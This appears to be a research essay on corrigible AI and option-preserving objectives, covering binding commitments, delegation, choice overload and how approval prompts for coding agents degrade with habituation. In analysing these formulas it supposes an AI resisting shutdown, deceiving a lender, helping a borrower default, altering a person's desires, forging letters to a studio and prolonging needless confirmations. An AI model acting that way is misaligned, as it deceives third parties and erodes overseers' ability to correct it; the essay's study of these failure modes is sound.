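The case for protection is also weaker here than in ordinary life. A man who takes a drunk friend's car keys has good reason to think the friend will thank him in the morning. Neither Harms's AI nor Heitzig and Potham's gives any weight to evidence that the principal will later approve. Both protect a range of possible future versions of the principal, most of which will never exist.

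An AI that estimated its principal's later wishes could protect him more sensibly, but it would bring back the problem of fully updated deference, which Harms's approach was meant to avoid. If the AI became confident enough that it knew what its principal really wanted, it would have no reason to obey when he told it to stop.

"Obstruction" seems the right word for an AI resisting shutdown. The people who press the button may know something the AI does not, and a mistaken AI cannot reliably rule this out. Withholding pills from someone in obvious danger is different, because the AI has evidence about that person, and wrongly withholding the pills would be easier to correct.

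Briefly delaying an irreversible act that the principal has ordered falls between obeying at once and refusing. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* holds that an AI can take some time to respond to a new order and still be corrigible, as long as the correction eventually takes effect. The essay rules out delays of billions of years but gives no specific limit.

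## Binding promises, self-restraint and delegation

Delaying an irreversible act helps a principal who may change his mind, but not one whose plan depends on being unable to. For example, a borrower who has to convince a lender that he will repay may achieve more if he deliberately gives up an option and the lender can see that he has.

### A loan that depends on a promise

Suppose a baker wants to borrow $100,000 from a wealthy private lender to open a second shop. The shop will bring in $150,000, and the lender wants $110,000 back. There are three possible outcomes, with gains in thousands of dollars:

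| Outcome | Baker's gain | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 0 |
| Loan, and the baker repays | 40 | 10 |
| Loan, and the baker defaults | 150 | −100 |

If no court will enforce the debt and the baker cares only about money, he will default, because defaulting leaves him $110,000 better off than repaying. The lender can work this out, so refuses to lend. Neither gains anything, although both would have gained from a loan that the baker repaid.

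Now suppose the baker signs a contract that lets the lender collect the $110,000 directly from the shop's takings. He can no longer default, so the lender makes the loan and the baker gains $40,000. Defaulting was worth the most on paper, but he could never have done it, because nobody would lend to him while he had that option.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general theory of such commitments. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he pointed out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This right makes a company's promises believable, although it looks like a burden when the company is facing a lawsuit. Without it, the company would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts.

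If an AI counts the baker's own moves, it considers only what he can do once he has the money. Without the contract he can repay or default, which is 1 bit of choice, and with it he can only repay, which is 0 bits. By this measure the contract removes 1 bit of choice, so the AI would advise him not to sign.

The result is different if the AI counts the outcomes the baker can attain given the lender's response. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power can do this because its formula includes other people's behavior. If the three outcomes are the baker's possible goals and there is no discounting, then without the contract he can attain only "no loan", because the lender refuses whatever he says. That gives him $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. With the contract, he can get the loan by applying or avoid it by not applying, so the contract raises his total to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

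Channel capacity gives the same two figures if the calculation includes the lender's refusal. The two counts differ because one assumes that the loan is made, while the other includes the lender's decision.

The gain also depends on how strongly the lender responds. Suppose the lender agrees with probability $u$ if the baker can default and with probability $b$ if he can't. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested exponent of 2, the baker's power is $\log_2(1 + 2u^2)$ without the contract and $\log_2(1 + b^2)$ with it. Signing raises his power only if $b$ is more than about 1.41 times $u$. If the contract raised his chance of a loan from 60% to 80%, his measured power would fall from 0.78 to 0.71 bits. An honest baker would still be glad to sign, but his measured power falls because the measure gives the goal of defaulting as much weight as the goal of repaying.

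Heitzig and Potham's formula averages the lender's behavior over all the goals he might have. With some of those goals, such as giving money away, he would lend without security. This raises $u$ and makes the contract look less useful than it is. The designer could correct for this by building ordinary lending habits into the AI's model of people.

### When the AI can undo the contract

Even an AI that favored the contract at first might work against it later. Once the baker has the money, the contract holds his score at 0 bits. If the AI could move the shop's takings to an account the lender can't reach, he would have a choice again and his score would rise to 1 bit. An AI that chooses the best-scoring action in each new situation therefore has a reason to help him default. A lender who knows this won't lend to anyone with such an AI.

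One of Schelling's examples has the same weakness. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third person is hard to reach. An AI that could cancel its principal's commitments, and would score better by doing so, would weaken them in the same way because it can always be reached.

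Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone's power, so the lender's loss counts too, but very little if he is rich. In the simplest version, each person with $I$ bits of power adds a penalty of $2^{-I}$. If the default reduces the lender's power from 10 bits to 9, his penalty rises by about 0.001, while the baker's falls by 0.5 as he goes from 0 bits to 1. A rule meant to protect people with little power would make it harder for them to borrow from people with a lot.

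The AI might still respect the contract for the sake of later borrowers, who would get no loans if lenders stopped trusting contracts. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow social norms that help most people attain their goals, and keeping promises is plausibly one such norm. The AI has less reason to respect the contract when nobody is likely to find out about the default.

The AI could also raise the baker's score more directly, by falsely convincing the lender that the baker will certainly repay. The baker could then attain all three outcomes, which gives him $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit under an honest contract. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other when true beliefs would lower their ability to attain goals. They suggest an extra penalty for differences between what people believe about others and how those others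 will behave.

An AI that is reluctant to close options could propose a series of small loans instead. Schelling recommended dividing a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once and each has a reason to keep the other's trust. If the baker could open his shop in ten equal stages, he would gain $11,000 by defaulting on one loan, while each further loan would be worth $4,000 to him. He would have a reason to repay as long as he expected at least three more loans. He would still be tempted to default on the last few, and a lender who foresaw this might refuse to start. Some projects also can't be divided this way because they need a single large purchase, such as an oven.

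### What the AI gains by binding itself

The lender would stop doubting the AI if the AI could bind itself not to interfere with the contract. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 9 is about an AI that binds itself, but in a different situation.

In the model, the AI can commit at the start to a rule for how it will act in every later situation. The only person is perfectly rational but does not know what the AI will do, and he considers every action possible unless the AI has ruled it out. His possible goals concern the world, not whether the AI made a commitment. Under these assumptions, an AI that always picks the best-scoring action does at least as well by committing, and usually better.

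Suppose an AI will bring a writer's car to either the north or south exit of a station, and he has to walk to one of them without knowing which one the AI will choose. He has three possible goals: to drive to one publisher, to drive to another, or to stay at the station. If he guesses, he finds the car half the time, so his power is $\log_2(1 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2)$, or 0.58 bits. If the AI commits to the north exit, he can attain any of the three goals with certainty, and his power is 1.58 bits. He gains one bit even if the AI would have gone to the north exit anyway.

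The proof generalizes this example. The AI commits to doing what it would have done without a commitment, so every plan the person could have followed before works as well as it did. He now also has correct beliefs about the AI, so for each goal he can choose the plan that really is best. His chance of attaining each goal rises or stays the same, and so does his power.

Proposition 9 also states that no other commitment would be better, but the proof appears to have a gap. It compares two plans the person might follow while the AI behaves the same way in both, when it would need to compare different ways for the AI to behave. In the example of the two contracts, the AI gains little by announcing that it will ignore the writer's order, and much more by binding itself to obey.

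This gap matters for promises like the baker's. He binds himself to repay because he would otherwise default, whereas the AI in the proof only reveals what it was already going to do. A person can plan around either commitment, but only the baker's removes a later incentive to break it.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version gives the AI a stronger reason to commit. As in their locked-door experiment, the AI assumes the person expects it to take the worst action it has not ruled out, so ruling out an action can only raise the person's estimate of what he can attain. They say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because people think this way. The AI might, for example, label its buttons and commit to following the labels. The 2026 version adds a case in which the AI labels several buttons with different rules of behavior, and the person presses one to bind the AI to that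 rule.

In all these cases, the AI makes the promise. Proposition 9 includes only one person, so he has nobody else to make a promise to. Heitzig and Potham write that they did not investigate how people affect one another's power. Their formula can record the baker's gain if someone supplies a good model of the lender, but neither paper shows that the AI would help a person bind himself. In the 2025 version, the person's beliefs about others are an input to the model, so the AI would not work out for itself why the baker's signature reassures the lender.

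The AI's promise to its principal is also easier to reconcile with corrigibility, because the principal could release the AI from it. If the writer decides he would prefer the south exit, he can release the AI from its earlier promise, since only he relied on it. Schelling distinguishes a promise to the other party, who can waive it, from a commitment that the other party has no power to cancel. The baker's promise is to the lender, so the lender may waive it, but the promise would be worthless if the baker or his AI could waive it.

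### Ulysses and the smaller menu

A person can also bind himself against his own later wishes, with no lender or seller involved. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 retrospective on his work, Schelling wrote that he had been applying the idea of commitment to problems of self-management.

The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of binding oneself in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. Elster defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The first decision must change something in the outside world, as tying Ulysses to the mast did, and a change that only adds options does not count.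 An AI whose objective is to maximize the number of things Ulysses can do on deck would untie him.

Economists have a formal version of this idea. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. They say that he has a preference for commitment if he strictly prefers part of a menu to the whole menu. In Kreps's theory of flexibility, by contrast, a larger menu is never worse. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions, the value of a menu $M$ is

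$$U(M) = \max_{x \in M}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in M} v(y)$$

Here $u$ is how much he values an option when he plans ahead, and $v$ is how strongly it tempts him when the time comes. He chooses the option with the highest $u + v$. The last term is the pull of the most tempting option, which he feels whether or not he gives in.

Suppose a writer plans to spend his mornings on a novel. Writing has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, and online poker has $u = 2$ and $v = 12$. If he can only write, his menu is worth 10. If he can also play poker, he plays, because $2 + 12$ is more than $10 + 0$, and the menu is worth $14 - 12 = 2$. If poker's pull were only $v = 5$, he would write, but resisting would take effort and the menu would be worth $10 - 5 = 5$. In both cases, he does better if somebody blocks the poker site. The block reduces his choice from 1 bit to 0, so counting his options ranks the worse menu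 higher.

Goal-attainment power allows for human error, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the writer manages to write with probability $p$ when he sets out to do so with poker available, his power is $\log_2(1 + p^2)$. With poker blocked, it is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Blocking the site never raises the score, because the measure counts giving in to temptation like any other goal.

The measure does better over a longer horizon. Suppose a finished novel would let him choose among four publishers. Without the block, he can attain each contract with probability $p$ and can certainly play poker, so his power is $\log_2(1 + 4p^2)$. With the block, it is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If $p$ is 0.5, the block raises his power from 1 bit to 2, and it helps as long as $p$ is below about 0.87. But the block raises his power because the novel leads to more options. It would not do so for a man who wants to stop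 gambling so that he can sit quietly with his family.

Advance directives in psychiatry raise the same problem with more at stake. In these, a person who is well states how he wants doctors to treat him if he becomes ill. Some directives are meant to be self-binding. A person with bipolar disorder who knows that he spends his savings and refuses treatment during manic episodes may ask his doctors to treat him next time even if he objects. An option-preserving AI that gave him control at every moment would follow his refusal, but one that counted his options over the following year might follow the directive, because he would still have his savings and his job.

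The later self may be the better judge of whether the directive should stand, because he knows what the treatment is like and the earlier self may only have imagined it. The earlier self may have written the directive under pressure from his family, or in fear after one bad episode. The later self may also have changed his mind for good reasons that his doctors mistake for symptoms.

The formula does not settle this either. Gul and Pesendorfer call $u$ the commitment ranking because it determines what the person would choose for himself in advance, but that does not make it wiser. A young man who has just joined a strict sect may want to make it impossible for his older self to leave, and his preference for a smaller menu has the same form as the writer's. The case for the psychiatric directive rests on evidence the sect member lacks, such as earlier episodes after which the person was glad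 to have been given the treatment he had refused.

### Changing the later self

Ulysses limited what his later self could do. An AI might instead change what a person's later self wants. Harms wrote in an online exchange that on Monday he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make that happen.

Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the person's instructions rather than act on Monday's wish, even if the person's distrust is unjustified. An AI that simply did what the person wanted might manipulate his Tuesday self to satisfy the wish. Harms thinks a corrigible AI could make the change if the person had ordered it. Another participant replied that a person in this position both wants and doesn't want to be changed, so the AI should ask him. Harms answered that the AI might not share the person's confusion, which brings back the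 problem of fully updated deference.

The example also shows a flaw in measures of open options. Suppose that on Monday he tells the AI to get him to exercise. Locking the television cabinet on Tuesday morning would remove an option, while altering his desires would remove none, because he could still watch television and just wouldn't want to. Altering his desires would also leave his goal-attainment power unchanged, since that covers every goal he might have. It would therefore score higher on both measures, although most people would object far less to the locked cabinet. Harms's formula at least penalizes altering his desires, through its similarity term.

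### An agent he can dismiss

Delegation can also limit what a person is able to do later.

Suppose the writer hires a literary agent whom he can dismiss at any time. The measure counts the writer's choices, including those he makes through the agent. On his own he can reach only one publisher, so his goal-attainment power is 0 bits if he is set on signing with someone. The agent can reach four and follows his instructions 90% of the time, which raises the writer's power to $\log_2(4 \times 0.9^2)$, or 1.70 bits. An AI using this measure would encourage him to hire the agent.

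It would be less helpful if he could reach all four publishers himself. He would then have 2 bits without the agent, and delegating would reduce this by 0.3 bits because the agent sometimes makes mistakes. He may still want an agent so he can spend his time writing. If the time he saves doesn't appear among his possible goals, the AI has a small reason to discourage him from using one.

A principal who delegates with the AI's help loses little, since he can dismiss the agent, but he can't necessarily undo what the agent has already done. For example, an agent with the authority to sign could close a final contract before the principal dismisses him.

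### A trustee he can't dismiss

Suppose a father puts his fortune into a trust for his children and gives up the right to change its terms or dismiss the trustee. He may want this because he expects to gamble or expects relatives to pressure him for money. If he could take the fortune back, the relatives would keep pressuring him.

The AI's response depends on whose choices it counts. If it counts only the father's, the trust is a pure loss. Ignoring everything else he owns, if he could have spent the money in eight ways, he goes from 3 bits of choice to 0 when he signs, so the AI has a reason to resist.

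An objective that covers everyone could favor the trust. Suppose each child goes from 0 bits to 1. Under Heitzig and Potham's simplest penalty, the father's loss adds $1 - 0.125 = 0.875$ to the penalty, and each child's gain subtracts 0.5. The AI would support a trust for two children and resist a trust for one, though the trustee's own power would change the totals slightly. The calculation doesn't include the father's reasons or his determination, so the AI might also press a father of two to set up a trust he doesn't want.

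If the AI complies and the trustee turns out to be dishonest, the father can't dismiss him. But the children can ask a court to remove a trustee who breaks his duties, and courts can usually do so. This makes an irrevocable trust much less dangerous than an arrangement that nobody can correct.

### An order to ignore later orders

The principal may also want the AI itself to be beyond his control. Schelling explained why an agent like this can be useful in bargaining. A company's buyer may have instructions to pay at most $16,000 for a house, while the directors who could change those instructions can't meet for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to hold out for more.

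Suppose the writer has his AI negotiate the sale of the film rights to his novel. A studio would pay up to $50,000, and he would accept as little as $30,000. On Monday he orders the AI to accept nothing below $45,000 and to ignore any new orders from him until Friday, when the studio has to decide. If the studio believes the AI will do this, it pays $45,000. If he could still take the order back, he might get only $40,000, so making it binding could earn him an extra $5,000.

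Different option-preserving objectives lead to different responses. An AI that counts how many orders the writer can give would resist this one, since he would lose four days of them. An AI that measures attainable outcomes and models the studio's response might accept the order or even suggest it, because it makes a price of $45,000 attainable. An AI that gives equal weight to the principal's later selves has a reason to refuse the order on their behalf. If nearly all the weight is on the present principal, as in Harms's repair, the AI may accept the order on Monday. But on Wednesday, the principal at that point tells it to settle for $40,000, and it obeys him. Because the studio can foresee this, the order achieves nothing.

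If the AI keeps to the order, the writer can't correct it until Friday. He might lose his nerve on Wednesday and tell the AI to stop, which is the kind of order he wanted it to ignore. But he might tell it to stop because he has discovered that it is sending the studio forged letters from a rival bidder. He could use the same words in both cases. To tell them apart, the AI would have to judge whether its own behavior had gone wrong, and it may be least able to judge this when its behavior has gone wrong.

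A principal's power to commit through an AI conflicts with his power to correct it, so an AI that is safer because it accepts correction is a weaker bargaining agent. The commitment works only if the AI will disregard the principal when he changes his mind, but corrigibility requires the AI to listen to him then.

If an uncorrected failure would cost the writer $200,000, the $5,000 gain is worth the risk only if the chance of such a failure by Friday is below 2.5%. A shorter period would reduce the risk. But he has to estimate the chance before he gives up control, and people who overrate their AI will be the most willing to give such an order. A capable AI could also do a lot of damage in four days.

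One compromise is for the AI to ignore new prices but still obey an order to shut down. The studio would then expect the writer to shut the AI down and accept $40,000 himself. A loophole that the other side can see weakens a commitment, as Schelling observed of threats.

The compromise works better if the commitment doesn't depend on the AI. The writer could sign an enforceable agreement with a third party that bars him from selling for less than $45,000 before Friday, whoever negotiates for him. If he then shuts down the AI, he loses the chance to sell that week without gaining the chance to sell for less. The studio has as much reason to believe him as before, and he can still stop the AI. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff from threats because they can't open it early. A time lock can jam, but unlike an AI, it can't send forged letters. If an AI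 helps its principal arrange such a commitment and then leaves it alone, he gets the benefit of binding himself and can still control the AI.

This solution is not available when the promise concerns the AI's own conduct. A bank might want to promise its customers that its AI will never pass their messages to the marketing department, even if the bank later orders it to. Customers have little reason to trust the promise if the AI will obey any new order. The bank could have the AI refuse that one act but accept shutdown and every other correction. However, the bank could still replace the AI with one that passes the messages on, so customers could rely on the promise only to the extent that replacing the AI would be expensive or embarrassing for the bank.

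When the principal is a group, the people giving such an order may not be the ones it restrains. Elster later argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often serve to bind other people, although writers describe them as a way for a society to bind itself. A board that expects to lose its majority could tell the company's AI to ignore new orders for two years. The board would call this a commitment, but it would prevent the next board from directing the AI during that time.

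## Too many options and too many questions: how the principal becomes undecided

Many principals, unlike the writer who tries to bind himself until Friday, are still deciding what they want when they turn to an AI. An AI whose objective rewards open options can keep them undecided without refusing any order, by finding more alternatives, warning that one is about to lapse, or asking again whether they are sure. How much harm this does depends on how people respond, which psychologists were studying long before anyone proposed such an AI.

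### Paying to keep a door open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game for money. The screen showed three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a random amount, while a click on another door moved the player there and paid nothing. For some players, all three rooms stayed available throughout. For the others, every click shrank the two doors they weren't using, and a door they ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

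In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each. Every room paid 3 cents a click on average, so the best plan was to pick a room and stay there. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average and gave up 14% of their possible earnings, compared with 7.5 switches and 8% for players whose doors stayed open.

Some of that switching could have been sensible, since the players had to discover what the rooms paid. In a second experiment, with 50 clicks, Shin and Ariely therefore told some players that the three averages were equal and gave others a practice game. These players switched less overall, but the effect of threatening to remove doors was not reliably smaller for them. Players whose doors could vanish also took longer to settle, returning to their least-used room until about the 27th click, while players with permanent doors stopped visiting theirs after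 about 10.

A third experiment added a fee of 3 cents per switch, and the threat still more than doubled switching. Based on the average payoff in Shin and Ariely's table for that experiment, 10 cents a click, the fee raised the cost of a switch by only 30%, though they describe it as doubling the cost.

The last experiment gives the most direct evidence of why people do this. Some players could bring a vanished door back for free, yet they still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players who lost doors for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that people dislike seeing an option disappear, and that a wish for flexibility explains less of their behavior. That seems the most likely explanation, but with only 91 players across five versions of the game, Shin and Ariely could easily have missed a modest effect of free reopening.

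Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect and found some of its limits. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) moved the game to imaginary casinos, where 63 students played slot machines in three rooms. In a casino with steady payoffs, students switched 5.5 times when the rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when rooms could close. They earned about the same per play either way, so the extra switching cost them a little under 4% of their winnings.

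Neth and colleagues also falsely told the students that machines in one casino paid less the longer they stayed, and that machines in another paid more. The threat of closure had a much larger effect on students who expected payouts to fall. Neth and colleagues argue that keeping alternatives open makes sense when one's present option gets worse with use, and is wasteful when it improves with use, as a language or a friendship does. They also criticize the original game because three separate doors suggest a real choice, but in three of its four experiments the rooms paid the same on average. In *When to Walk Away* (2009), by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, people with nine options gave up the poor ones more readily when these were easy to tell from the good ones.

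The players whose doors stayed open by themselves settled soonest. An AI that kept its principal's options open without notifying him or using his time or money would put him in their position and might help him decide. An AI that told him whenever an option was about to lapse would put him in the position of the players whose doors could close. Suppose the writer prefers the third publisher, and his AI tells him that the second publisher's offer expires tomorrow. If he behaves like those players, he will spend the afternoon getting the second offer extended. The AI's score rises because the offer is still open, but he has put off signing by a day.

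### Choices a person can still take back

An AI could let its principal decide and then keep the decision reversible for as long as possible. People tend to ask for this, but it may leave them less content.

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied students on a photography course. Each student printed two photographs and had to give one up. Some could swap their choice over the following days, and the rest had to decide for good. The students who could not swap later liked the print they had kept more than the other students liked theirs. Other students, asked to predict how much they would like their print, expected no difference. Given a choice between a course with swaps and one without, about two-thirds of students chose the one with swaps.

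The usual explanation is that people make the best of decisions they can't change and keep judging the ones they can. In support of this, Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster (2011) reported in *Keeping One's Options Open* that people who had just made a reversible decision did worse on a test of working memory, as if part of their attention was still on the decision.

The results weaken one argument for option-preserving objectives, that people show by their requests how much they value being able to change their minds. The students who asked for swaps were asking for something that would probably have made them like their photographs less. But the results don't show that an AI should make its principal's choices final for his own good. A photograph is a small matter, and a person who has signed with a failing publisher needs a way out more than he needs to feel settled.

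### How long should the menu be?

The best-known evidence that too many options put people off comes from Iyengar and Lepper (2000). In *When Choice is Demotivating*, they set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped at it bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

Later results were much less consistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was almost zero ($d = 0.02$, where 0.2 counts as small). Results varied widely between experiments, with some showing overload and others showing that people did better with more options.

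Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, started from that variation. They analyzed 99 results from about 7,200 participants and sorted them by four conditions: how complex the options were, how difficult the task was, how unsure people were of their own preferences, and whether they meant to choose or only to look around. Once they took these conditions into account, they found a reliable overload effect. The two analyses are compatible because an effect that appears only in some conditions can average out to zero. The later one is more useful here, though researchers who sort studies after the results are known have some freedom in how they sort them.

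A long list does not by itself stop people from choosing. Someone who knows which jam he likes can find it among 24. The risk that he won't choose is greatest when the options are hard to compare and he doesn't yet know what he wants, as with many of the decisions he would consult an AI about. The AI can lower this risk by sorting the options or explaining how they differ.

Heitzig and Potham build a limit on the menu into their objective. In their Proposition 7, the AI chooses how many options $k$ to offer. Each leads to a different outcome, and the person's possible goals are those $k$ outcomes. He doesn't always pick the option he wants. In the model of error they use, known as Boltzmann rationality, he is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, so a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. His chance of getting what he wants is

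$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

Since this is the same for every goal, his goal-attainment power is

$$I = \log_2\left(k\,p^{\zeta}\right) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2\left(e^{\beta} + k - 1\right)$$

where $\zeta$ is the exponent that rewards reliability. A longer menu raises the first term, because he has more goals within reach, but it also increases the amount subtracted at the end. His power is highest where the two changes cancel:

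$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

When $\zeta = 2$, this gives a limit of about 6 options for a person with $\beta = 2$ and about 19 for one with $\beta = 3$. An AI that maximizes empowerment has no such limit, because $\log_2 k$ grows by one bit each time the number of options doubles.

| Options offered | Empowerment (bits) | Picks the right one, $\beta = 2$ | Power (bits), $\beta = 2$ | Picks the right one, $\beta = 3$ | Power (bits), $\beta = 3$ |
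|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.63 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 60% | 1.09 | 80% | 1.94 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 29% | 0.69 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 13% | −0.22 | 29% | 2.08 |

The limit improves on counting options, but it is loose. At the menu length that maximizes the AI's objective, the first person picks the wrong option four times in ten and the second nearly half the time. With $\zeta$ at 2, the formula lengthens the menu for a more careful person until he, too, is right only slightly more than half the time. A writer choosing among six final contracts with these odds of error would probably prefer a shorter list. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 would cut the menu for a person with $\beta = 2$ to three options, and he would then be right 79% of the time.

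The AI also has to know $\beta$. If it offers 19 options because it mistakes a $\beta = 2$ person for a $\beta = 3$ person, his success rate falls from 60% to 29%. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to change with the situation and suggest that an AI could estimate it from observation. Research on choice overload supports letting $\beta$ vary, since the same number of options can be easy in one setting and confusing in another.

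The model leaves out two things that matter more for an undecided principal. The person in it always picks something, so he can choose wrongly but can't walk away without choosing, as most of the shoppers at the large jam display did. The proposition also limits the length of each menu but not the number of menus. An AI that cares about the writer's power in later periods could bring him a sensible list of six publishers on Monday and another six on Tuesday.

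The proposition also doesn't determine which six publishers he should see if fifty would take his book. An AI that forms no view of his actual goals has no reason to prefer one set of six over another, so it may leave out the publisher he would have chosen.

### Asking again

Heitzig and Potham treat confirmation in a similar way in Proposition 8. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, and each time he speaks, he says the wrong thing with probability $\epsilon$. The AI decides beforehand on a number of rounds $k$, made up of his order and $k - 1$ confirmations. If he confirms the order every time, the AI carries it out. If he ever fails to confirm it, they start over.

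He gets the right result in a single pass with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$ and the wrong one with probability $\epsilon^k$. Otherwise he has to start over, with probability $q_k = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k$. Each pass takes $k$ periods, and a discount factor $\gamma_h$ reduces the value of a late result. Adding up all the passes in which he might succeed gives his capability:

$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\, q_k}$$

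The AI picks the $k$ that makes this largest. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, two rounds are best, so the AI asks for one confirmation:

| Rounds | Capability | Chance that the AI ends up doing the wrong thing | Average wait (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% | 4.1 |

The second round removes most of the risk and adds only a short delay. The third removes most of the remaining risk, but that risk is so small that removing it isn't worth the delay.

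By the same formula, the number of confirmations the AI asks for rises with the person's error rate, then falls. The AI acts on the first order if the person errs 1% of the time, asks for one confirmation at 10% and asks for two at 30%. At 48% it goes back to one, because a person that unreliable keeps rejecting his own correct orders. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI maximizing empowerment takes no account of human mistakes and so wouldn't ask for confirmation to guard against them.

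This is a sensible explanation of why asking "are you sure?" once is useful but asking five times is not, though it applies only to the perfectly impatient AI in the proposition ($\gamma_r = 0$), which has already committed to obeying. An AI that values the person's later power also gains from the delay itself.

A rough calculation indicates the size of this effect. Suppose the order permanently leaves the person with 0 bits of choice, and time continues afterwards. The simplest form of the AI's penalty, $2^{-I}$, is then 1 for each period after the act. With two rounds, it is about 0.54 for each period before the act, because he still has nearly one bit of choice. If his power stays roughly constant during the questioning and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, the AI scores best with about six rounds. He would then wait eleven periods on average, and his capability would drop to 0.895, barely higher than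 if the AI had never asked him to confirm anything. These figures are not Heitzig and Potham's, and the best number of rounds depends on the parameters.

The model also assumes that asking the principal a question doesn't change his answer. A real person who is asked "are you sure?" for the third time may suspect that the AI knows something he doesn't and begin to doubt an order he was right to give, or he may stop reading the questions.

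### When the answer is always yes

Programmers who use AI agents answer many such questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking, because a careful user will approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention, a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent without knowing what the researchers were measuring. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session,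 and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

These figures come from a company, which published them to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the less careful ones, the fall from 17% to 5% overstates the effect of repetition. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands the experimenters had made obviously dangerous.

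These figures can be used to estimate how much a confirmation helps. Suppose one request in ten is a mistake, as in the example for Proposition 8. If the person checks as carefully as the model assumes, his confirmation lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2%. If he approves 97% of the good requests and 86.4% of the bad ones, it lowers the chance only to 9%. At these rates, the formula gives a capability of 0.891 with or without a confirmation. With the 5% refusal rate from late in a session, the confirmation leaves him slightly worse off, because it delays him and adds almost no protection. The numbers are only illustrative, since they treat a dangerous command as if it were a mistaken order, but they show how much the case for asking again depends on the person reading the question each time.

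Independent studies have found similar results, though none measures attention to prompts as directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The share was nearly the same, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

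In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. This matters for an AI that treats past approvals as evidence of what its principal wants.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and people's files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive reader could miss the risk. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

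A longer record comes from code review, where people decide whether to accept changes that an agent proposes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such changes over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments they left fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would explain both more approvals and fewer comments.

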